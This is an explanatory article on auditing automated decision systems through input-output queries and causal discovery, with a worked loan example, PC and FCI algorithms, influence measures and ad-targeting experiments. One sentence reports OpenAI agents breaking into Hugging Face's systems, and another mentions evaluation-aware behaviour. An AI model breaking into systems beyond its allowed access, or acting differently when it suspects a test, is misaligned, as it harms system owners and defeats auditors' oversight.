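# Causal discovery from input-output queries as an audit method for automated decision systems

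## Auditing a decision system from the outside: access, questions and causal terms

Causal discovery from input-output queries is a method for auditing automated decision systems. The auditor sends inputs to a system, collects the outputs, and uses the pairs to work out which inputs, or which facts about the people they describe, affect the decision. The tools come from causal inference, the part of statistics that tries to separate causes from associations.

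An automated decision system is software that takes in information about a person or a case and returns a decision, or a score that someone then acts on. *Black-Box Testing and Auditing of Bias in ADM Systems* (2024) lists creditworthiness and criminal recidivism among the subjects of such decisions, along with the many small decisions involved in ranking and filtering content on social networks. A system may be a bank's one-line lending rule or a language model with billions of parameters that screens CVs, but the two look much alike from outside because each takes an input and returns an output.

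### Who audits, and what they get to see

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, sort auditors by their relation to the operator, the organisation that runs the system. Internal auditors work for the operator, external auditors are independent but hired by it, and third-party auditors, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits, have neither tie. Auditors with weaker ties to the operator tend to have less access. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, describe the access each type of auditor typically has: the operator's own teams see everything (white-box access), trusted third parties see part of the system (grey-box), regulators have white-box or grey-box access, and outside researchers, civil society and ordinary users see only inputs and outputs (black-box). Black-box access is also called query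 access, because the auditor can send inputs to the system and read its outputs but can't see its code, weights or training data.

Firms resist giving more access, mostly on grounds of trade secrets and privacy. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, describe the dispute as unresolved. Cen and Alur also cite cybersecurity. They add that some third-party auditors have only the access a customer has, because they never tell the operator about the audit.

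Cen and Alur argue that every audit needs at least query access, because the same training data or training procedure can produce many models that behave differently. Evidence about the model in use can come only from querying it or inspecting it directly. They compare query access to crash-testing a car without being able to take it apart, and they concede that a crash test doesn't show what the designers intended.

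Privileged access does not always include the right to send queries. After OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues point out that the investigators could not query the main model involved.

### The legal setting

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the audit must compare selection rates across categories of sex and of race or ethnicity, using data from the tool's past use on real candidates. Auditors may use test data only if there is too little of this data. The New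 York State Comptroller called the law's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The EU's AI Act classes credit scoring for loans and CV-sorting software as high-risk. According to the European Commission, the resulting duties include risk assessment, good-quality data, logging, documentation and human oversight. These duties do not apply yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses like these, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as lifts and toys. Even then, authorities may not be able to query a system. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) interprets the Act as giving market surveillance authorities the training and testing datasets and, in limited circumstances, the source code, but normally no right to feed a model new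 data and see what it returns. A regulator may therefore have the training data but be unable to query a system that a journalist can query through a web form.

### Two distinctions

For causal questions, whether access is black-box or white-box matters less than where the inputs came from. Chosen queries are inputs that the auditor composed. Recorded decisions, such as the data that Local Law 144 requires, are logs of real cases whose inputs the auditor did not choose. The usual definitions of access do not clearly separate the two. Cen and Alur's examples of black-box access include both sending prompts to ChatGPT and observing the ratings that a hiring algorithm gives to job applicants, but the second involves chosen queries only if the auditor wrote the applications. Features in a log are correlated, because people with the same job or income tend to live in some places and not in others.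 An auditor who composes the queries controls how the features are correlated.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) draws the other distinction, between the true features of an object and the values entered into the algorithm. The text in a gender field is a formal input, while the applicant's actual gender is a real-world feature. The two normally agree, so people treat them as the same thing, but an auditor can change the text in the field without changing anyone's gender.

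### A loan example

Suppose a bank's online form has fields for gender, income and postcode. The system approves applicants who have a high income or live in postcode A, and refuses everyone else. Half of applicants have a high income, independently of gender and postcode. Among applicants, 80% of men and 40% of women live in postcode A.

| Income | Postcode | Decision | Share of men | Share of women |
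|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | A | Approve | 40% | 20% |
| High | Elsewhere | Approve | 10% | 30% |
| Low | A | Approve | 40% | 20% |
| Low | Elsewhere | Refuse | 10% | 30% |

The system refuses only people who have low income and live outside A. They make up 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of men and 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of women, so the bank approves 90% of men and 70% of women.

Many audits measure this kind of gap. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) describes a regulator who sets a tolerance for the disparity in approval rates between groups. With a tolerance of ten points, this bank would fail because its gap is 20 points. A New York bias audit would report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. Here the ratio is 0.70 / 0.90, or about 0.78, just under the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule, a US guideline for hiring.

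An auditor can estimate such a gap with little access to the system's internals. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes, then trained a neural network to estimate each gap from queries and responses. They varied the network's access to the classifier's internals, its number of queries (from 4 to 100) and its size. Access mattered less than the other two. But a gap is a difference between two averages, and an auditor can't tell from its size what caused it.

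Now suppose the auditor can choose which queries to send. The system approves a form for a man with low income in postcode A, and still approves it when the auditor changes only the gender field to "woman". It refuses a form for a woman with low income elsewhere, and still refuses it when the auditor changes the field to "man". Changing the gender field would not alter the decision on any possible form, since gender does not appear in the rule. Changing the postcode, however, flips the decision for anyone with low income.

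It is correct both that there is a 20-point gap between men and women and that the gender field has no effect. The two findings are compatible because the postcode is a proxy, an input that carries information about a sensitive attribute (a feature, such as gender or ethnicity, that should not affect the decision). If men and women apply in equal numbers, two thirds of the applicants from postcode A are men.

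*Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) contrasts a bank that uses postcodes in place of race with one whose choice of postcodes is not correlated with race, and argues that such cases are hard to distinguish using associations alone. Some legislators have restricted the use of proxies directly. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using zip codes as a proxy for protected classes when they use AI in employment decisions, according to the National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

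### The causal terms

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one per variable, that gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and noise. In the formal version that Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting*, use, the model consists of observed variables, unobserved background variables, a function for each observed variable, and a probability distribution over the background ones. One such model for the loan example has four equations, in which each U is a background variable:

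- gender = U₁
- income = U₂, which is high or low with probability ½ each
- postcode = f(gender, U₃), which comes out as A for 80% of men and 40% of women
- decision = approve if income is high or postcode is A, otherwise refuse

Only the last equation describes the bank's system. The others describe the applicants, and an auditor cannot test them by querying the bank. The example assumes that gender influences where people live.

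A causal graph shows the same structure without the numbers, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect: gender → postcode → decision ← income. "Direct" is relative to the variables in the graph, as Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) note in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*. If gender affected postcode only through occupation, adding occupation to the graph would remove the arrow from gender to postcode. A more careful graph would also separate people's actual attributes from the form fields that record them. Actual gender would then have one arrow to the gender field, which has no outgoing arrows, and another to actual postcode, which affects the decision through the postcode field.

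An intervention, written do(x), sets a variable to the value x from outside and leaves the other equations unchanged. Its result can differ from what the auditor observes in recorded data. Among recorded applications with "woman" in the gender field, the approval rate is 70%. If the auditor instead takes the forms of all applicants, half of them men, and writes "woman" on every one, the rate is 80%. Writing "man" on every one also gives 80%. Janzing and colleagues explain that under an intervention the other inputs keep the distribution they have among all applicants, whereas selecting the women's forms from a log also selects the women's postcodes. Under do(actual gender = woman), the postcodes change too, through the postcode equation in the model above, and the rate is 70% again. To use the notation, the auditor must therefore specify whether the question is about the gender field or the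 person's actual gender.

A hidden confounder is an unrecorded common cause of two variables, which makes them vary together even if neither causes the other. Suppose the bank's log records the branch where each person applied but not their postcode. Everyone in postcode A uses the north branch, and everyone else uses the south. Approval rates in the log are 100% for the north branch and 50% for the south. Sending a southern applicant to the north branch would not help, because the applicant's postcode affects both which branch they use and the decision.

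Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is fixed, knowing one does not help to predict the other. Gender and approval are dependent among applicants as a whole (90% against 70%). But the bank approves everyone in postcode A and half the men and half the women outside it, so gender and approval are independent given postcode.

Constraint-based causal discovery works backwards from patterns like this one to the graphs that could have produced them. The PC algorithm, a classic method that Sani and colleagues describe, starts with every variable linked to every other and deletes links as independences turn up. On a large log of the loan data, with no hidden confounders, it would go as follows:

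1. Gender and income are independent, and so are income and postcode. Both links go.
2. Gender and decision are independent given postcode, so that link goes too. What remains is gender–postcode, postcode–decision and income–decision.
3. Income and postcode are independent among all applicants but not among the successful ones, where everyone from outside A has high income. Two separate causes of one effect produce this pattern, so both arrows point at the decision.

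The tests do not determine the direction of the causal link between gender and postcode. The auditor has to add the assumption that moving house does not change anyone's gender. If there may be hidden confounders, the tests determine less, and the result is a partial ancestral graph (PAG), which shows what all the causal structures consistent with the tests have in common.

All of this depends on faithfulness, the assumption that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph and not from effects that happen to cancel. The bank could easily make effects cancel. If it also approved two thirds of the women its rule now refuses, men and women would both have an approval rate of 90%. Gender and approval would then be independent, and the algorithm would delete the link between them even though gender had become part of the rule.

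### Does gender cause the decision?

In fair lending, *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (2022) poses the causal question as "Does a protected attribute cause a particular decision outcome?" Four views lead to different answers for the loan example. Those who treat queries as experiments on the system's inputs say no, because changing the gender field does not change the decision. Those who think auditors should learn causal graphs over features people understand say the answer depends on what the data support once postcode and income are in the graph. Those who want a causal model of the applicants say yes, through the postcode, provided that gender affects where people live. Those who think queries alone cannot support an audit say the exchange with the bank does not settle the question.

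The disagreement is largely about three assumptions. The first is independent interventions: the auditor can change one input without changing others, and picks its values without regard to anything else that affects the output. The second is that there are no hidden confounders, meaning no unrecorded common cause affects the variables under study. The third is that mechanisms are stable, so the rule from inputs to outputs stays the same across the times and settings the auditor compares. This third assumption fails if the system shows evaluation-aware behaviour, meaning its output depends on whether a query looks like a test.

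## The view that queries are experiments on the system's inputs

An auditor who sends a form, changes one field and sends it again has run an experiment. On this view, such experiments are enough to learn what a system does with its inputs, so the auditor doesn't need causal discovery algorithms.

The PC algorithm works from recorded data, which often don't show which of two variables affects the other, or whether a hidden confounder affects both. An auditor who sends queries knows the direction in advance, because the system receives the form before it makes a decision. Choosing the form's values at random rules out confounders. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) traces this idea to Ronald Fisher, who pointed out in the 1930s that drawing a variable's value at random, independently of everything else, removes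 the influence of all its other causes. If a random number generator fills in the gender field, nothing in an applicant's life can affect both that field and the decision.

The auditor of the loan system can draw nearly all of the causal graph before sending any queries. Each field has at most one arrow to the decision, and there are no arrows between fields because the auditor fills them in separately. The auditor still has to find out which of the three arrows exist and how much each one matters. If two forms differ in only one field and get different decisions, that field has an effect. This conclusion does not require faithfulness, because it compares two individual decisions rather than averages, in which effects could cancel.

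### Setting a formal input

Janzing and colleagues put the view in formal terms. They treat the system as a function f that takes inputs X₁, …, Xₙ and returns an output Y. An intervention changes only the formal inputs the auditor sets. The real-world features behind them may affect one another in any way, and may share hidden causes, but none of that matters here because the intervention doesn't touch them. If T is the set of inputs the auditor fixes, and X_rest stands for the others, then

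E[Y | do(X_T = x_T)] = E[f(x_T, X_rest)]

To compute the right-hand side, the auditor takes a large sample of real applications, overwrites the fields in T, submits the forms and averages the decisions. At the bank, if every postcode field is changed to "A", everyone is approved. If every postcode is changed to "elsewhere", only the high earners are approved, who are 50% of applicants. If every income field is changed to "low", only applicants from postcode A are approved, who are 60% of the total if men and women apply in equal numbers. The only causal knowledge this requires is that the inputs cause the output. Some of the edited forms may describe nobody who exists, but the system still returns a decision on them.

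The formula matters because some methods for explaining decisions use a different average. Many explanation methods rely on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it. To explain one decision, the method reveals the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each input with the average change in the expected output that comes from revealing it. This requires an expected output for cases where only some inputs are known. The conditional version averages over the recorded cases that share the known values, while the interventional version uses the formula above.

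Janzing and colleagues compare the two on a function with two inputs, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which ignores x₂ completely. In the data both inputs are 0 half the time and 1 half the time, and they always agree. For a case where both are 1, the expected outputs are:

| Inputs revealed | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | ½ | ½ |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 1 | ½ |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

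In the conditional version, revealing x₂ first raises the expected output from ½ to 1, and revealing it second changes nothing. Its credit is the average of ½ and 0, or ¼, even though the function never uses it. In the interventional version, x₂ gets no credit and x₁ gets the full ½. The same problem would arise with the bank's gender field. Revealing that an applicant is a woman lowers the conditional approval rate from 80% to 70%, so the conditional version would attribute part of a refusal to gender even though the field played no part in the decision.

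SHAP is a popular software package for Shapley explanations. Its designers proposed the conditional version in theory but used the interventional one as an approximation because it was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation was right, and that researchers who tried to bring it closer to the conditional version were making it worse. In their 1,000 trials on smartphone sensor data with linear models, the interventional version also came closer to the true contributions. The two-input example is a better argument than this test, because what they count as the true contribution in a linear model is exactly what the interventional formula gives, so the test isn't fully independent.

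### Finding the inputs that matter

A real form may have hundreds of fields, and the auditor has to find the relevant ones first. Suppose that each field has two possible values, and that the system is deterministic and treats each form independently of earlier ones, so the same form always gets the same decision.

The obvious procedure is to send one form and then change each field in turn, which takes n + 1 queries for n fields. What it finds depends on the starting form. This is what happens at the bank, where changing the gender field never has an effect:

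| Starting form | Decision | Change income | Change postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, A | Approve | No effect | No effect |
| High income, elsewhere | Approve | Refuse | No effect |
| Low income, A | Approve | No effect | Refuse |
| Low income, elsewhere | Refuse | Approve | Approve |

An auditor who starts from an applicant with a high income never sees the postcode affect the decision. If that applicant also lives in postcode A, the auditor would conclude that the bank ignores all three fields.

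In larger systems too, changing a single input often has no effect on the output. Datta, Sen and Zick, in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, trained a classifier on the Adult dataset, a set of US census records, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. For more than half of the 19,537 people they checked, replacing any single input with other values never changed the prediction.

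*Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens* (Biradar, Viswanathan and Zick, 2021) looks instead for minimal sets of inputs, which can flip the decision when changed together but contain no smaller set that can. For the high earner in postcode A, the only such set is income and postcode together. In the paper's own example, a lender requires a credit score over 700 and a balance over $3,000, so it rejects an applicant with a score of 750 and a balance of $2,500. The minimal set is the balance alone. These sets make good explanations, but their number can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, so an auditor can't expect to list them all for a large system.

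Halving finds one relevant input with far fewer queries. The auditor starts with two forms that got different decisions and builds a third, taking half of the differing fields from one form and half from the other. The decision on the third form must differ from the decision on one of the first two. The auditor keeps the third form and the one whose decision differs from it, which now differ in only half as many fields, and repeats. If the original forms differ in n fields, this takes about log₂(n) queries, or about ten for a thousand fields. The remaining pair differs in a single field, and changing that field changed the decision.

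At the bank, the auditor might start with the forms of an approved man with a high income who lives in A and a refused woman with a low income who lives elsewhere. Changing the gender and income fields on the man's form gives a woman with a low income in A, whom the bank approves. This form differs from the refused one only in postcode, so one query is enough to show that postcode matters. If the auditor changed the postcode first, the search would end at income instead. Halving always finds a relevant input, but the order of the fields determines which one.

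To look for more fields that matter, the auditor can draw a random application, keep the fields already known to matter, redraw all the others, and see whether the decision changes. If it does, the auditor can start a new halving search from the two applications. That search must end at a new field, because the applications agree on all the old ones. If 300 random pairs show no change, the auditor can stop with some confidence. If redrawing the remaining fields changed the decision in more than 1% of pairs, the chance of 300 unchanged pairs in a row would be less than 0.99^300, or about 5%.

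An auditor who changes only the gender field on 300 random applications and sees no change in the decisions can rule out, at about 95% confidence, that the field decides more than 1% of cases. In general, if all m pairs of original and altered applications receive matching decisions, the auditor can rule out effects on more than about 3/m of cases. Excluding a rule that affects one applicant in 10,000 would take about 30,000 pairs. These proportions refer to the population from which the auditor drew the applications.

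### Why an audit is easier than causal discovery

Eberhardt and colleagues calculated how many experiments are needed, in the worst case, to identify every causal relation among N variables, assuming no hidden confounders, feedback loops or sample selection bias. The number is N − 1 if each experiment randomises only one variable, and log₂(N) + 1, with the logarithm rounded down, if an experiment can randomise any number of variables at once. Each experiment is a whole randomised study, large enough to reveal every independence exactly, so these numbers are not query counts.

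One experiment is not enough because each pair of variables needs two tests. Suppose an experiment randomises V but not W. If the two vary together whatever else the researcher holds fixed, V is a direct cause of W. If they are independent, there may be no arrow between them, or the randomisation may have cut an arrow from W to V. Only a second test, with W randomised or with neither randomised, can distinguish these possibilities. A test that randomises both cannot detect an arrow between them.

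An auditor doesn't need the second test, because a decision can't change the form that led to it. The auditor also doesn't need to look for arrows between fields, so a single experiment that randomises all the fields at once is enough. For a form with 20 fields and one decision, N is 21, and the general result requires five experiments, or 20 if each one randomises a single variable. The auditor's one experiment tests all 20 pairs of a field and the decision. It doesn't test the 190 pairs of fields, but the auditor already knows how those came about.

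### Measuring how much an input matters

Knowing that a field can change a decision doesn't tell the auditor whether it accounts for a gap between groups. Datta, Sen and Zick designed Quantitative Input Influence (QII) for this. The auditor picks a quantity of interest Q, such as the approval rate among women, and computes it on real applications. The auditor then replaces input i on every form with a value drawn at random from the values it takes among all applicants, and computes Q again. The influence of i is the difference:

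influence of i = Q(real inputs) − Q(inputs with i redrawn)

Their running example is a moving company whose hiring software receives both gender and the ability to lift heavy weights. The two are correlated, and the software hires 20% of women. Redrawing the gender field at random doesn't change the number of women hired, but redrawing lifting ability raises it, so the software is using lifting ability. The distinction can matter in court, because US discrimination law may allow an employer to defend a lifting requirement as a business necessity.

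For the bank, let Q be the gap between the approval rates of men and women, which is 20 points. Redrawing either the gender field or the income field leaves Q unchanged. If the auditor redraws the postcode, 60% of each group's forms have postcode A, the bank approves 80% of both groups, and the gap disappears. The auditor can attribute the whole gap to the postcode field without a model of the applicants.

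Datta, Sen and Zick also compared QII with measures of association. They trained four kinds of classifier on two datasets, with and without gender as an input. For logistic regression on the census data, the correlation between gender and the prediction was 0.218 with gender and 0.215 without it, but the influence of gender fell from 0.036 to exactly zero. An auditor looking only at correlations could hardly have told the two classifiers apart.

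Measuring influence takes far more queries than detecting it. By the paper's estimate, 37,000 samples bring a measurement within 0.01 of the true value with at least 95% probability, whereas a halving search can find a relevant field in ten queries. To measure influence, the auditor also needs a dataset of real applications to draw from, which an outsider with a web form may not have.

Hansen and Loftus (2023), in *Model-Agnostic Auditing*, criticise the partial dependence plot, a popular chart that shows the average output for each value of one input, because averaging can hide interactions between inputs. If a lender favoured women in one postcode and men in another by the same amount, the chart for gender could be flat. Paired queries don't have this weakness, because the auditor sees each changed decision separately. It is harder to answer Hansen and Loftus's other objection, that a chart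 of the system's inputs may not reveal discrimination through a proxy when the sensitive attribute is not among those inputs.

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) describes a method that audits each hiring decision with two queries. The auditor sends the application unchanged, then sends it again with the sensitive attributes, and any proxies the auditor chooses to include, set to the values of a favoured group. The difference between the two scores measures how much those fields mattered. If the scores fall on opposite sides of the pass mark, the method flags the decision.

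Barach tried this on a logistic regression trained on the census data, treating an income above $50,000 as a successful application. Switching applicants to the favoured values flipped 8.0% of the 14,653 test decisions. In 0.90% of decisions, a rejection became an acceptance; one of these applicants' scores rose from 28.1 to 66.3. In 7.1%, an acceptance became a rejection, which is unexpected if the new values are the favoured ones.

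Barach reports that a reviewer who checks the 5% of decisions with the largest shifts in score will find 55% of the wrongly rejected applicants, while a reviewer who picks by group membership will find 6%. This comparison understates how useful the method is, because the two queries already show which decisions flipped and in which direction. The reviewer could go straight to the 0.90%.

The result depends heavily on which fields the auditor resets. At the bank, resetting only the gender field would flag nobody, while setting gender to "man" and the postcode to "A" would flag every refusal. Both experiments are sound, and their results differ only because the second assumes that the postcode is a proxy and not a legitimate reason. Barach's results show the same problem. Reversing every flagged decision raised the ratio of women's success rate to men's from 0.078 to 0.449, well short of the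 0.8 that the four-fifths rule requires. The remaining gap came from education and working hours, which Barach had classed as merit but also correlate with sex.

### Systems that cannot be reset

This section has so far assumed that the same form always leads to the same decision, but many systems don't work like that. An advertising network stores what a browser did earlier, and the ads it shows depend on budgets and on other users, so an auditor can't return the network to its starting state and repeat a query.

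Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014), in *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, studied this case with tools from computer security, where information flows from an input to an output if changing only that input can change the output or its probabilities. They proved that this happens exactly when the input has a causal effect on the output, as defined in structural causal models. A researcher can therefore use ordinary experimental methods to find out whether a website uses some piece of information.

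They also proved two discouraging theorems about systems that an auditor cannot reset. The first is that no black-box analysis that ever reports a flow of information can be certain of it. Suppose an auditor sends a series of inputs, reads the outputs and concludes that gender affects the ads. Another system could have produced the same series of outputs whatever the inputs were. The auditor would have seen the same thing and reached the same conclusion, which would have been false. With a reset, the auditor could replay the series with different inputs and expose the impostor. The second theorem is the reverse: no analysis that ever reports the absence of a flow can be certain either, since the system might have responded differently to inputs the auditor never sent. (This assumes that the sensitive input can take at least two values, and the output too.)

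Their solution is to accept a probable conclusion instead of a certain one. The auditor starts many fresh browsers, each of which looks like a separate user, and randomly assigns them to two groups. One group gets the treatment, such as visiting websites about cars, and the other doesn't. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the browsers' starting conditions differ systematically between the groups, and using more browsers makes it less likely still.

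The auditor then uses a permutation test to measure how surprising the result is. The auditor chooses a measure of how much the two groups' ads differ, computes it, and recomputes it for every possible shuffle of the group labels. If the treatment had no effect, the real labels are no more likely than any other shuffle to produce a large difference. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a difference at least as large as the real one. Ten browsers can form two groups of five in 252 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/252, or about 0.004. An earlier study of Google's ads by Guha and colleagues used three browsers, and Tschantz and colleagues point out that three browsers can't produce a p-value below 1/6.

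The permutation test does not assume that the browsers are independent of one another, and they weren't. In one experiment, browsers that ran alone saw 37 different ads between them, while browsers that ran alongside seven others saw 25. Tests that assume independence can produce many false positives when observations are dependent. Tschantz and colleagues ran 20 comparisons in which neither group received any treatment. The chi-squared test, which assumes independent observations, found a significant difference in 12 of them. Each of the three permutation tests found a significant difference in one, as expected at a 5% threshold.

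*Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (Datta, Tschantz and Datta, 2015) describes AdFisher, a tool that automates such experiments. Because the ads on offer change over time, AdFisher runs browsers in blocks of ten and compares each browser only with others in the same block. In May 2014 the researchers ran 100 blocks. Half of the 1,000 browsers set their gender to female on Google's Ad Settings page, and half set it to male. All then visited the top 100 employment websites and collected ads from the *Times of India*.

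The researchers trained a classifier on the ads of 900 browsers to predict each browser's gender setting, so they did not have to guess in advance which ads would differ. They then tested it on the other 100 browsers. It was right 93% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After correction for the other gender experiments, the p-value was below 0.00005. The ads that best identified the male group were for a coaching service for executive jobs paying over $200,000. Google showed them 1,852 times to the male group and 318 times to the female group.

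The experiment changed the gender setting, not anyone's actual gender, so the finding concerns a formal input. It also doesn't show who was responsible, because Datta and colleagues treated Google, the advertisers and the websites as one black box. Google may have picked the audience, the advertiser may have asked for men, or software may have learned that men clicked on the ad more often.

Another experiment gave a more robust result. Browsers that had visited websites about substance abuse received 3,309 ads for a rehabilitation centre, and the control group received none, although the Ad Settings page showed no sign that Google had recorded the visits. The effect reappeared in all three variations the researchers ran in July.

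When the researchers repeated the gender experiment in July, the classifier was right only 55% of the time, and the result was not significant (p = 0.20). The other three gender experiments were also inconclusive. A permutation test can provide evidence of an effect but cannot establish that there is none, so these results do not show that Google had stopped using the setting. In the July repeat, the coaching ads appeared only 48 times, too rarely for a significant result, and all 48 went to browsers set to male.

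## The view that causal graphs should be learned over features people understand

The bank's form has three fields, and an auditor can ask a sensible question about each. An image classifier's inputs are pixels, and the effect of changing a single pixel is of little interest to an auditor. An auditor would rather know whether a bird classifier responds to the shape of the wing, or whether a medical one responds to fluid around the lungs. Sani and colleagues, who first circulated their paper in 2020 and published the final version in 2025, argue that auditors should learn causal graphs over features like these. They add that the graphs must allow for features missing from the auditor's list.

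Testing single pixels also reveals little about what a classifier does. Changing one background pixel usually has no effect, but replacing the whole background behind a bird may change the label.

Sani and colleagues take their idea of explanation from the philosopher James Woodward. A feature helps to explain the output if, under suitable conditions, some intervention on it would change the output's distribution. Correlation is not enough because it has no direction. A flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow and not the other way round, even though anyone who knows the sun's position can calculate either from the other.

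### Why some features will be missing

In this model of how an image comes about, the true label (say, whether a patient has pneumonia) affects the features a radiologist would notice, and these features may affect one another. The features determine the pixels, and the pixels determine the classifier's output. Two features of the same illness will both correlate with the output, even if the classifier responds to only one of them.

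Nothing can confound the pixels and the output, because the output is a function of the pixels alone. But a feature and the output can be confounded, because whoever lists the features can't know whether the list is complete. Suppose a classifier responds to fluid around the lungs, but the list omits fluid. If the fluid has made part of a lung collapse in many patients, collapsed lungs will correlate with the output even though the classifier ignores them, because the fluid causes both.

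An omission can also distort Shapley values, even in the interventional version that Janzing and colleagues defend. Sani and colleagues give an example with three features, all influenced by the true label, and an output

Ŷ = μ₀Z₁Z₃ + μ₁Z₁ + μ₂Z₂

where the μs are constants. Take a case in which Z₁ has exactly its average value. With all three features in the calculation, the credit for Z₁ works out at −½μ₀ times the covariance of Z₁ and Z₃, a measure of how much they vary together. If the auditor leaves out Z₃, the formula becomes (z₁ − E[Z₁])(μ₀z₃ + μ₁), which is zero because z₁ equals its average. A feature that affects the output gets no credit. The example is narrower than it looks, though, since the incomplete formula usually gives Z₁ some credit whenever its value is not average. An auditor who checked many cases would still notice Z₁, but would get the size of its contribution wrong.

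Other researchers have designed causal explanations for features that affect one another. Loftus, Bynum and Hansen introduced causal dependence plots in 2023, which chart the output against one feature while letting the features it influences change too. For the bank, an ordinary partial dependence plot of gender would be flat at 80%. A causal dependence plot would show 90% for men and 70% for women, because it would change the postcodes as well. In *Counterfactual explanability of black-box prediction models*, Gao and Zhao (2025) define a measure for a prediction model's inputs and the interactions between them. It is modelled on heritability, the share of the variation in a trait that twin studies attribute to genes.

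When features affect one another, both methods need someone to supply a causal graph. Sani and colleagues also object that causal dependence plots assume no hidden confounding among the chosen features. Their own method learns the graph instead. The auditor sends the system images that people have already labelled with features, and records each output next to the image's labels. This requires only query access and no image editing. But the features are still correlated as they are in the world, so the table of labels and outputs has the same weakness as a log of recorded decisions.

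### The PC algorithm

The PC algorithm, which recovered most of the loan graph earlier, assumes that there are no hidden confounders. Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes (2019), in *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models*, explain it with four variables. In the bank's log these could be income, postcode, the decision, and whether the applicant later complains, if we suppose that only the decision affects complaints. As before, the algorithm starts with every variable linked to every other, and deletes the link between income and postcode because the two are independent. It then continues as follows:

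1. It tests the remaining pairs again while holding one neighbouring variable fixed, then two, and so on until it runs out of neighbours. Once the decision is fixed, neither income nor postcode helps to predict a complaint, so both of those links go.
2. It looks for chains A – B – C with no link between A and C. If it found A and C independent without holding B fixed, it points both arrows at B, which makes B a "collider". Income and postcode were independent with nothing fixed, so the result is income → decision ← postcode.
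3. It orients other links where the existing arrows force a direction. The link between decision and complaint must point at the complaint. Otherwise the decision would be a collider between income and complaint, and those two would have been independent without fixing the decision.

Most of the causal information comes from step 2. If B caused A or C, or passed an effect from one to the other, A and C would be associated until the researcher fixed B. They can be independent from the start only if both arrows point at B.

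PC leaves a link without a direction when no rule applies to it. Its later steps use the results of earlier ones, so a single wrong test can affect the whole graph, according to *Causal discovery methods in psychological research*.

### FCI and how to read its graphs

The FCI (Fast Causal Inference) algorithm drops the assumption that there are no hidden confounders. It marks each end of a link separately. A tail at a variable means that it causes the variable at the other end, an arrowhead means that it doesn't, and a circle means that the tests don't determine which. FCI starts with a circle at every end and replaces as many as it can. In *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026), a remaining circle means precisely that some graphs that fit the independences have a tail there and others that fit equally well have an arrowhead.

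FCI also needs more tests than PC. Without hidden variables, any two variables that lack a direct link become independent once the algorithm fixes some set of their neighbours. *Comparison of strategies for scalable causal discovery of latent variable models* explains that this no longer holds when variables are hidden, so FCI runs a second round of tests that may also fix more distant variables. According to *Learning high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with latent and selection variables* (2011), this round means FCI requires dramatically more computation than PC. FCI then resets all the marks to circles, finds the colliders again, and applies a list of orientation rules to produce a PAG.

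Sani and colleagues give FCI one piece of background knowledge, which is that the output does not cause any of the features. A classifier can't change what is in an X-ray by classifying it. (In a bank's log, this holds only if the features date from before the decision, since a refusal may affect a person's later income.) The assumption puts an arrowhead at the output end of every link, so there are only a few possibilities for a feature Z and the output Ŷ:

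| Link | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Z → Ŷ | Z is a cause of the output, directly or through other variables |
| Z ↔ Ŷ | Z is not a cause of the output, and a hidden common cause affects both |
| Z ◦→ Ŷ | Z is a cause, or there is a hidden common cause, or both |
| No link | Z and the output are independent once some set of recorded features is fixed |

The last row is easy to misread because gender has no direct link to the decision in the full loan graph but still affects it through the postcode. An auditor therefore has to follow whole paths, not just look at the links that end at the output.

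A plain arrow from Z to the output may also leave out a hidden cause that the two share, because the graph allows only one link between any two variables. *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) describes such arrows as able to "hide" confounding. Sometimes the rest of the graph rules this out, and the arrow is then called "visible". In the simplest case of the definition in *Constraint-Based Causal Discovery using Partial Ancestral Graphs in the presence of Cycles* (2020), the arrow is visible when a third variable has a link with an arrowhead at Z and no link to the output.

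### The loan example without the postcode

Suppose the bank's log records gender, income and the decision, but not the postcode. Gender and income are independent, so FCI deletes the link between them. Gender and the decision are dependent, and they stay dependent when income is fixed, because the bank approves 80% of men with low income and 40% of women with low income. Income and the decision are dependent too. The decision is therefore a collider, and the PAG is

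gender ◦→ decision ←◦ income

No rule applies to the two circles, so FCI can't determine whether gender is a cause of the decision or merely shares a hidden cause with it.

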